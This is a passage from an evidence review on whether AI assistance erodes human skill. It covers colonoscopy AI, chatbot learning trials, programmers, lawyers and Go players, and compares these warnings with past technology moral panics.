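Budzyń and colleagues think the randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. The same doctors often work both with and without AI in a trial, so if using AI makes their unaided work worse, the trial measures the benefit against a lowered baseline.

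A much larger American study avoids this problem. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the health service for veterans randomly chose which hospitals received AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 without it, so the two changes differed by 4.9 percentage points. The hospitals without the software are a fair comparison because their doctors had no AI to become dependent on.

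### When the gain outweighs the loss

Whether AI improves detection overall depends on how often doctors work without it. Let *g* be the gain in the detection rate with AI and *l* the loss without it, both measured in percentage points from the rate before doctors began using AI. If doctors perform a share *s* of examinations without AI, the average change is (1 − *s*)*g* − *sl*. When both *g* and *l* are positive, AI raises overall detection as long as *s* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*).

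The table applies this to the Polish starting rate of 28.4 per cent.

| Assumption | Gain with AI | Loss without AI | AI is better overall if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI adds 8 points to the old rate, as the pooled trials suggest, and the Polish loss is real | 8 | 6 | Fewer than 57% of examinations are without AI |
| AI adds 8 points to the reduced Polish rate of 22.4% | 2 | 6 | Fewer than 25% are without AI |
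| AI caused all the changes seen in Poland | −3.1 | 6 | Never |
| AI adds 8 points and does no harm to unaided detection | 8 | 0 | Any examinations use AI |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 examinations are done without AI. Under the first assumption, doctors find adenomas in 72 more patients with AI and six fewer without it, a net gain of 66. Under the second, the net gain is only 12. Under the third, doctors find adenomas in about 34 fewer patients overall.

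Given the American results, the third assumption seems unlikely to hold in general. They cover every examination at the hospitals with AI, including those where doctors didn't switch it on, so the 4.9-point gain already accounts for any loss in unaided detection. Most doctors there used AI for the great majority of examinations, and the calculation is most favourable when use is that high. As in the invented aviation example, though, a loss of skill can still do harm despite a net gain. If the Polish loss is real, restoring the old skill would help doctors find adenomas in six more of every 100 patients they examine without AI.

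The calculation also treats the loss of skill as fixed, but it could grow as doctors get less practice. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With their best automated checker, people and machine together catch 99.3 per cent of errors, so the organisation stops routine practice, and its staff catch only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With their least informative checker, staff keep practising and catch 75 per cent. These numbers come from assumptions, not from measurements of doctors, but they show why a hospital that uses AI for almost everything shouldn't assume that a small loss of skill will stay small.

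Adenomas are also only a proxy for the outcomes patients care about. Many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. HMP Global Learning Network describes an encouraging conference paper in which 0.11 per cent of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 per cent before it. But colonoscopy may have improved in other ways between the two periods.

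### Trainees and other specialties

For trainees, the main risk is never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists didn't get worse after using AI, but they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. They also gained more than a year of experience during it. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether they would have learned more without AI.

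*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later performed better on measures of quality. This is only mild evidence against never-skilling, because the study covered six doctors and looked back at existing records.

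Several prominent studies in radiology and pathology have tested doctors while they were using AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. That is a much better result than the older mammography software achieved.

Wrong advice from these aids can still mislead clinicians. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Emely Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among pathologists, who dropped a correct initial judgement for wrong AI advice in 7 per cent of cases. Tsim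 and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. None of these studies tested whether using AI had weakened anyone's unaided skill.

### Scores for older aids and colonoscopy

| Claim | Electrocardiogram readings and older mammography software | AI in colonoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | Untested: the main studies didn't record how much doctors still practised without the aid | Mixed: endoscopists' eyes move less with AI on, but they still inspect the bowel themselves |
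| Loss | Untested: the studies compared work with and without the aid, not unaided skill over time | Mixed: unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Norway or Japan |
| Need | Supported: doctors have to catch the computer's mistakes, and often don't | Supported: the software can't flag a growth that the doctor never brings into view, and some examinations take place without it |
| Net harm | Mixed: electrocardiogram readings improved accuracy overall, but mammography software caused more false alarms at some centres without finding clearly more cancers | Unsupported: detection rose across a large American network, and no trial has found an overall decline |

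The score for loss in colonoscopy covers any fall in unaided detection, including one caused by reduced effort rather than lost skill. The Polish result is much weaker evidence of lost skill specifically.

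## Experiments on generative AI and human skill

A chatbot can write an entire essay or solve an entire equation, whereas colonoscopy software only points to a suspected growth and leaves the rest to the doctor. A chatbot can also explain how to do the task, so it could either replace practice or make practice more useful. Most experiments on this question have tested whether people learn something new, which is relevant to never-skilling. A few have tested how hard people try just after they lose the help, and even fewer have tested whether people keep a skill they already had.

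### Mathematics practice in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Some used a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4, that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. The rest practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

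| Group | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If students without AI had averaged 50 marks in the exam, the open-chatbot group would have averaged about 41.

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school judging the open chatbot and the tutor by practice work alone might have thought both were dramatic successes. On the exam, students who had used the chatbot did worse than those who had practised alone. The tutor's hints prevented that harm, but students who had used it did no better than those who had practised alone, despite their huge gain in practice grades.

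The result looks worse than those of the calculator trials, which found no general loss of unaided arithmetic. One likely reason is that a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a pupil with an open chatbot can paste in the question.

### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested adults learning at work. The researchers asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

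According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

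(Anthropic describes the gap as 17 per cent, the same figure as in the Turkish exam, but here it means 17 percentage points. Relative to the other group's score, the AI group did about 25 per cent worse.)

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| Use of AI | Developers | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
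| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the first three rows average 33 per cent and the last three 69 per cent, which is slightly above the average for developers who had no AI. So the whole deficit came from half of the AI users. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. All the developers took the quiz within minutes of finishing the task, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later.

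### Trials in which AI users learned more

By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more when they could use AI. The experiment gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

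The gains were 0.28 standard deviations on the first test and 0.21 on the second. The second gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, though none did on the second. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

The two groups studied for about the same time, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In ordinary coursework they might have finished sooner instead, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

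Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised trials that gave people AI while they were learning and then tested them without it. Access to AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. Many of these trials tested purpose-built tutors, so the average doesn't show what happens when students use whatever chatbot they like.

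The measured benefit of AI help also depends on the comparison group. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes a mathematics trial with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who received no help. But almost any decent explanation might beat no help, and the gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from the gains from help written by human tutors.

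Improvements in written work also do not always come with gains in knowledge. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites a trial in which 117 university students revised essays with different kinds of support. ChatGPT improved the essays most, but its users gained no more knowledge than the other students and were no better at applying it elsewhere. But the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes an experiment in which law students who used AI to draw together legal materials were later better at applying the rules without AI, which surprised the researchers.

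### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with an AI assistant that already had each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

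| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second trial.

The first trial exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, they kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 in the other group. In the second trial, they screened people beforehand with an unaided test, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

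The AI users skipped more problems, but that explains at most about half of each gap, so they must also have made more mistakes on the problems they tried. People don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the AI users had probably missed practice that the others got, or no longer felt like making the effort, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

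In the second trial, the participants with AI also reported how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access to it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked only for hints or clarification did about as well as people who never had AI. This is encouraging but calls for caution, because people who had the assistant and didn't use it scored 12 points higher than people without access (third row). The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were presumably more motivated or better at fractions, even though the groups had scored similarly on three easy questions at the start. If self-selection can produce a gap that large, it could also explain why people who asked for hints did better than those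 who asked for answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse after losing it, but how much they still reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked.

### Workers who already had the skill

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known workplace study, covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the newest and least skilled gained most.

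The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, so the researchers could check whether agents had become dependent on it. During these outages, agents finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they had the assistant. The gain was small one month after an agent first got the assistant, and larger after three months. This suggests that the agents had learned from its suggestions.

The estimates are noisy, though, and outages may have coincided with unusual kinds of chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted during outages, not whether the agents solved the customers' problems. The agents had also kept in practice, because the assistant normally made no suggestion in 30 to 40 per cent of chats and they followed only about 38 per cent of the suggestions it did make.

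In a more controlled test, which David Autor and colleagues registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), some lawyers received a specialised drafting tool and others worked as usual. The newsletter The Signal reports that the trial included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms and lasted three months. On a later task without AI, the lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others.

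The overall average combines different results for senior and junior lawyers. Senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports no average gain among junior lawyers, but more of them produced either good work or poor work. The tool may have taught some juniors while doing for others the work they would have learned from. With 133 people, the margin of error on the overall result is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the true gain could be close to zero, but a large loss is unlikely.

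### Go, chess and programming contests

Professional Go players may not use a computer's help in competition, so their games are a record of unaided skill. For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose soon after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

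The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the new programs, but the timing makes another cause less likely. A more serious problem is that a program graded the play, so players who memorised the openings it rated highly would score well whether or not they understood them.

Yao describes a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find the moves, whereas a coding assistant can replace the programmer's own practice.

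Yao studied whether AI use affected skill among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from their practice records, such as how often they solved a problem at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, each standard deviation increase in signs of AI use was associated with slightly less improvement, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. Among competitors who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, there was no clear relation. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better team scores, though this result was borderline (p = 0.055).

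Strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, so the measure may not distinguish skill from AI use. Users who passed unaided qualifying rounds had, by definition, acquired the skill.

### Less effort while using AI

Two widely quoted studies from 2025 provide weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from their own essays. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper, cites the study as evidence that relying on AI raises the risk of cognitive decline.

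Weaker brain activity during a task may only mean that the tool is doing some of the work, as when people follow satnav directions. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers had to take ChatGPT away, and only 18 people came back for the session in which the groups were switched. Nine of them had been using ChatGPT and were now writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had already practised this three times.

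Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported doing less critical thinking on their tasks, while those who trusted themselves more reported doing more of it. The researchers did not test how well participants could think critically without AI. Someone who puts little effort into checking a routine email may still be able to find the flaws in a bad argument.

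*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a more recent survey of programmers, is more relevant to disuse. Respondents said that with AI they learned fewer new languages or learned them more superficially. Such answers are decent evidence of what people have stopped doing, but they don't show how well people could still do it.

### What jobs require

Skill requirements can change while workers' abilities stay the same, as happened in weaving. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) examined American occupations from 2011 to 2025 using O*NET, an official database that rates the abilities, skills and knowledge each job needs. Within occupations, greater exposure to AI was associated with higher requirements for certain capabilities, but the more exposed occupations came to need a narrower range of capabilities.

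Suppose a job used to need ten capabilities at a moderate level and now needs seven, two of them at a high level. Braverman would recognise the loss of all-round skill, but calling the job simply less skilled would be misleading. Cantarella and colleagues measured what jobs demand, so their results don't show whether workers have lost the skills their jobs no longer require. Most of the period they studied also came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and occupations exposed to AI may have been narrowing for other reasons.

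### Why the results differ

Whether people ask AI for answers or hints explains some of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later scores, by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in three trials and by 0.78 in the fourth. In the fifth, learners gained no more from a guided tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, learners given written advice pasted in fewer questions, but their exam results didn't improve.

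Most of these effects are far smaller than the gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two halves of Shen and Tamkin's AI group. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap came from differences between the programmers.

People can also learn from AI answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which students benefited from trying mathematics problems before seeing the AI's response. In their own study, the agents who followed the assistant's suggestions most closely did better during outages, while those who often ignored them showed no gain. The fraction trial found the opposite pattern.

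Feedback may account for the difference. A suggested reply to an angry customer is an example of the skill, and the agent soon sees whether it works, but the answer "7/12" doesn't show how to subtract one fraction from another. Go players get feedback similar to the agents', because they can compare their own move with the program's and see how the position develops. Another possible explanation is that more motivated agents followed more suggestions and also learned more.

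People also need a reason to learn. In the fraction trial, participants earned the same fee regardless of how well they did, and 61 per cent of those with AI used it mainly to get answers. Contractor and Reyes told their students that they would have to show what they had learned and that their pay depended on it. Only 9 per cent of the AI users in their study had it do all the work, and another 27 per cent had it do some. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study knew that they would take a quiz, but they earned a flat fee and had instructions to work as fast as they could.

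In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students who let AI write everything handed in much better essays than students without AI. A week later, when they wrote unaided, they did no better than those who had worked without it. This fits the explanation, although only about six students had let AI write everything.

### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours. They can show that copying answers teaches people little in one session, but the effect over several years could be larger or smaller. Small losses might build up if each missed lesson makes the next one harder to follow, or shrink as people learn when to use AI and schools change the homework they set.

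*越会用AI的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes a 30-month study by three economists of 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county. The share using AI rose from almost zero in September 2022 to 80 per cent in June 2025. Users' homework marks were 18 per cent higher, and the time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. In monthly exams without AI, they scored 20 per cent lower than pupils who didn't use it.

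That difference, 1.4 standard deviations, would put the average user at about the 8th percentile of non-users. No trial described here found harm on that scale, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference. Pupils chose whether to use AI, and those who were falling behind or losing interest may have been more likely to let it do their homework. Contractor and Reyes report that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished homework fastest, and that users who took as long as non-users scored the same as them. We would expect this pattern if copying reduces learning, but also if uninterested pupils rush their homework.

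Trattner describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people used AI to check information over several weeks. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell during that time. Everyone in the study had AI, so there was no comparison group to show whether AI caused the decline. The participants may just have grown tired of the task.

Studies of established skills cover even shorter periods. In Tatel's pooled studies, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month when people stopped practising entirely. At that rate, the patent lawyers would have lost about 0.24 standard deviations in three months even if they had given up drafting by hand, and a loss that small would be easy to miss in a trial of 133 people. What they learned from the tool could also have hidden such a loss. A five-year follow-up of the senior lawyers would be much more informative than another three-month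 trial.

In long trials, people in the comparison group may not stay away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25 to 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The share would probably be higher over several school years, which would make the groups more alike and hide any harm. Schools could instead randomly choose which classes take regular tests without AI and compare all the pupils several years later, which wouldn't require any group to avoid AI outside the tests.

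The experiments also used models that are now old, GPT-4 for the Turkish students and GPT-4o for the programmers. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to reduce learning further, because users no longer have to think about what to ask at each step. Better explanations could instead increase learning.

### Scores for learners and experienced workers

| Claim | Learners | Experienced workers |
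| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | Mixed: most AI users in the fraction trial asked for answers, but most in the essay trial used AI to help them understand | Mixed: programmers say they learn fewer languages, but customer-support agents ignored most suggestions |
| Loss | Mixed: open chatbots reduced learning in some trials, but the average effect across 14 others was a small gain | Unsupported over a few months: support agents and senior lawyers did better unaided after using AI. Nobody has tested the effect over years |
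| Need | Mixed: pupils still take exams without AI, but nobody has shown how much of what they miss they will need as adults | Supported: the support agents had to work through outages, and consultants had to handle a task that GPT-4 got wrong |
| Net harm | Mixed: trials found small average gains in learning, but the Chinese pupils who used AI did much worse in exams | Unsupported: support agents resolved more problems and lawyers drafted better work |

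In an experiment that Yao describes, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The result is evidence of automation bias, not of lost skill. Newer models can do many tasks that GPT-4 couldn't, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much skill their users need now.

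## What separates accurate warnings from moral panics

People often predict the effects of a new tool from those of an older one. They argue that chatbots will do little harm because calculators did little, or that doctors will lose skill because pilots did. People can support either conclusion by choosing the right example, so it helps to compare how all the past predictions turned out.

| Warning about | Disuse | Loss | Need | Net harm |
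| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones and remembered numbers | Supported | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
| Writing (Thamus) | Mixed | Unsupported | Untested | Untested |
| Repetitive work (Smith) | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Not claimed |
| Factory machines (Marx) | Supported | Mixed | Not claimed | Mixed |
| Management and machines (Braverman) | Mixed | Mixed | Not claimed | Untested |
| Calculators | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Unsupported |
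| Autopilots: flying by hand | Mixed | Mixed | Supported | Unsupported |
| Autopilots: navigation and diagnosis | Supported | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Satellite navigation: drivers | Supported | Mixed | Mixed | Unsupported |
| Satellite navigation: ships' officers | Mixed | Untested | Supported | Untested |
| The web and deep reading (Carr) | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
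| Accounting software | Supported | Supported | Supported | Untested |
| Electrocardiogram and older mammography software | Untested | Untested | Supported | Mixed |
| AI in colonoscopy | Mixed | Mixed | Supported | Unsupported |
| Generative AI: learners | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Generative AI: experienced workers | Mixed | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

The need claims had the strongest support. Of the ten that have been tested, the evidence supports six and is mixed on four. For the disuse claims, it supports five and is mixed on ten. The loss claims had weaker support, with two supported, nine mixed and two unsupported. Nobody has yet shown net harm for any tool in the table, though six of the net harm claims are untested. The two autopilot rows share one score for need and one for net harm, so these totals count each shared score once.

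Critics have therefore been fairly good at predicting that people would practise less and that somebody would still need the skill, but poor at predicting that a tool would make things worse overall.

### What makes a warning a moral panic

People often dismiss a warning by calling it a moral panic. *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) made the term famous by studying how Britain reacted to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who fought in seaside towns in the 1960s. According to The Open University's *Media and moral panics*, Cohen found that the press had turned rather ordinary events into sensational news. The young people became "folk devils", figures onto whom others could project all kinds of anxieties.

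In the introduction to a later edition, Cohen lists five elements that other scholars have drawn from his definition:

- Concern: people worry about a real or imagined threat.
- Hostility: they are angry with whoever embodies it.
- Consensus: most influential people agree that it is serious.
- Disproportion: they exaggerate the number of cases or the harm.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and dies down again.

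Garland (2008) argues in *On the concept of moral panic* that this list omits the soul-searching that goes with a panic and the belief that the behaviour is a symptom of a wider decline.

Only disproportion bears directly on whether a warning is accurate, and judging it requires a measurement. In Cohen's example, a country gets about 200 false asylum claims a year. Someone who says bogus claimants are flooding the country is exaggerating, but nobody could know that without the figure. Calling a warning about skill a panic likewise requires some evidence of how much skill people have lost.

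Several warnings in the table do not meet Cohen's criteria for a moral panic. Wiener and Curry, Bainbridge, and the accounting researchers wrote for specialists and did not cast anyone as a villain, and the worry about autopilots has lasted more than forty years. The outcry over calculators was closer to a moral panic because it involved talk of cheating and falling standards.

People in a moral panic can also be reacting to a real event but wrong about its cause. After two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, newspapers blamed a horror video. Police later checked the families' homes and rental records and found that nobody had watched it or anything like it. Someone who blames calculators for poor arithmetic could be making the same mistake, even if the arithmetic really is poor.

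### Why the alarm keeps coming back

In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans had owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and owned 44 million by 1940. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. The article divides such episodes into four stages:

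1. A technology spreads quickly, and people blame it for some change in society that already worries them.
2. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look protective, and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again with the same basic questions.
4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

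The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in 1954 that comic books contributed to children's maladjustment. His work helped bring in laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

Orben's account explains why an outcry is weak evidence of harm, but it fits the warnings about skill less well. Most of its examples are forms of entertainment that people feared would cause addiction, violence or depression. Even if comics didn't cause delinquency, pilots could still forget how to navigate. Research on skill also has a body of findings that carries over from one tool to the next, which Orben finds missing from research on media. Psychologists had spent decades measuring how fast unused skills fade before the autopilot became a concern.

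### The case for ignoring such warnings

If people complain about whatever is new, their complaints are not evidence that a particular tool does harm. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to think it corrupts the young. They note that complaints about the printing press came mostly from when printing was new, but they take no position on whether any particular technology does harm. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes similar "panic cycles" over privacy, from early portable cameras to drones, and suggests that some current worries about AI may fade in the same way.

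Sceptics can also point to many failed forecasts about work. *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?* (Thierer, 2023) reproduces a 1963 *LIFE* magazine cover that announced a "point of no return for everybody" because of automation. In 2015 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that manufacturing would lose 814,000 jobs between 2014 and 2024. Thierer replies that it gained 620,000 between 2011 and 2021, although the two periods only partly overlap. In an earlier article, *Technopanics and Threat Inflation* (2013), he argued that people should deal with any valid concerns about technology mainly by learning and adapting, not through regulation.

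In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) distinguish three fears dating back to the eighteenth century: that machines will take people's jobs, that they will make work or life less human, and that technological progress will run out. Predictions of mass unemployment were "by and large, wrong". Early machines could replace only some human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Economists of the time also failed to foresee new industries such as telegraphy, where a displaced weaver's child might find work as an operator.

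Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that everyday technology weakens the mind, but cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using computers.

The sceptics' best evidence, though, is in the last column of the table. Several tools have been tested on their overall results in large studies, and the predicted harm did not appear.

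### A false alarm with a true claim inside it

None of this shows that the narrower warnings were wrong. The number of jobs in an economy doesn't measure what the people in them can do. Even the fear of job losses, which proved wrong for workers as a whole, was justified for some of them, according to Mokyr and colleagues. Factories quickly displaced hand-loom weavers and frame knitters after 1815, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

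A worry can also fade because people no longer need the skill, even when almost everyone has lost it. Hardly any children can use logarithm tables, for example, but few parents are upset about it.

Garland warns that crude uses of the idea of moral panic hide the underlying problem. His example is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to show that fears about child pornography on the internet were exaggerated. Jenkins found so much of the material that he tried to raise the alarm instead. Garland uses the term "denial" for the opposite of a panic, when people react too little to something serious.

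A sweeping warning can therefore include an accurate claim about a skill. For example, a 1980 prediction that autopilots would make flying more dangerous and pilots worse at navigating unaided would have been wrong about the danger but probably right about the navigation.

### Which features marked the accurate warnings

The table below sorts the 13 tested loss claims by five features that might help identify accurate claims in advance. Each cell gives the number of supported, mixed and unsupported scores, in that order.

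| Feature | With it | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The warning concerns a narrow skill | 2, 6, 1 | 0, 3, 1 |
| People largely stopped practising | 2, 3, 0 | 0, 6, 2 |
| Trainers had already reported losses | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 8, 2 |
| The evidence includes performance without the tool | 2, 6, 2 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Teaching or regular practice clearly continued | 0, 3, 1 | 2, 6, 1 |

The two predicted losses rated as supported both involve narrow skills. None of the general warnings about the mind, from Thamus, Smith and Carr, has been rated as supported. But many narrow warnings, including those about calculators and colonoscopy, were rated mixed or worse, and customer-support agents seem to have improved. Narrow claims are also easier to test, so a broad warning might be rated poorly even if it were true.

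Almost every critic relies on the idea that unused skills fade, and laboratory research shows that they generally do. The cases differ in whether people actually stopped using the skill. They largely did in five of the 13 cases, and both losses supported by evidence are among those five. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because two losses placed at random among the 13 cases would both land in that group about one time in eight. The other three cases in the group also don't fit the pattern. Phone users stopped memorising numbers and drivers stopped planning routes, but nobody has shown that either group lost the underlying ability. Machines ended most hand weaving, but the skill required across all jobs didn't clearly fall.

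Reports from trainers deserve more weight than general complaints, though only the aviation warnings clearly included them. The airline trainers had watched the same copilots move from automated jets to older ones, which gave them a crude before-and-after comparison. Working close to learners isn't enough by itself, since school inspectors were already complaining about pupils' skills before the calculator existed.

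All the clear verdicts came from testing people without the tool. Two supported the warnings and two went against them, so the use of such a test suggests that the evidence is good, but not that the warning is accurate.

Continued teaching or practice seems to protect skills, since the evidence doesn't support a loss in any of the four cases that clearly had it. Early teaching alone did not preserve the 747 pilots' navigation skills. Pupils in the English calculator project got plenty of practice in mental arithmetic, so the project doesn't show that skills survive without practice.

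*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) sorts the cases differently, by whether a tool replaces human thinking (neutral), enhances it (beneficial) or displaces it (harmful). The same device can fall into different groups for different users. A calculator displaces the skill of a child who hasn't learned to add, but does no harm to an adult who has. This scheme usefully accounts for the user as well as the tool, and it fits the poor results for nine-year-olds. But Guest describes displacement partly in terms of deskilling, so one may have to know that a skill has declined before applying the label. The claim that adults lose nothing is also untested.

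### When people still need the skill

The marker for the need claim is different: whether a person must take over when the automation fails. Guest quotes Ponomareva, who wrote in 1998 that no automatic system is absolutely reliable, and that a cosmonaut who had lost skills by only watching the equipment would probably not carry out the right procedure in an emergency. The same reasoning applies to autopilots, ships' navigation and medical software, and the evidence supports the need claim for all three.

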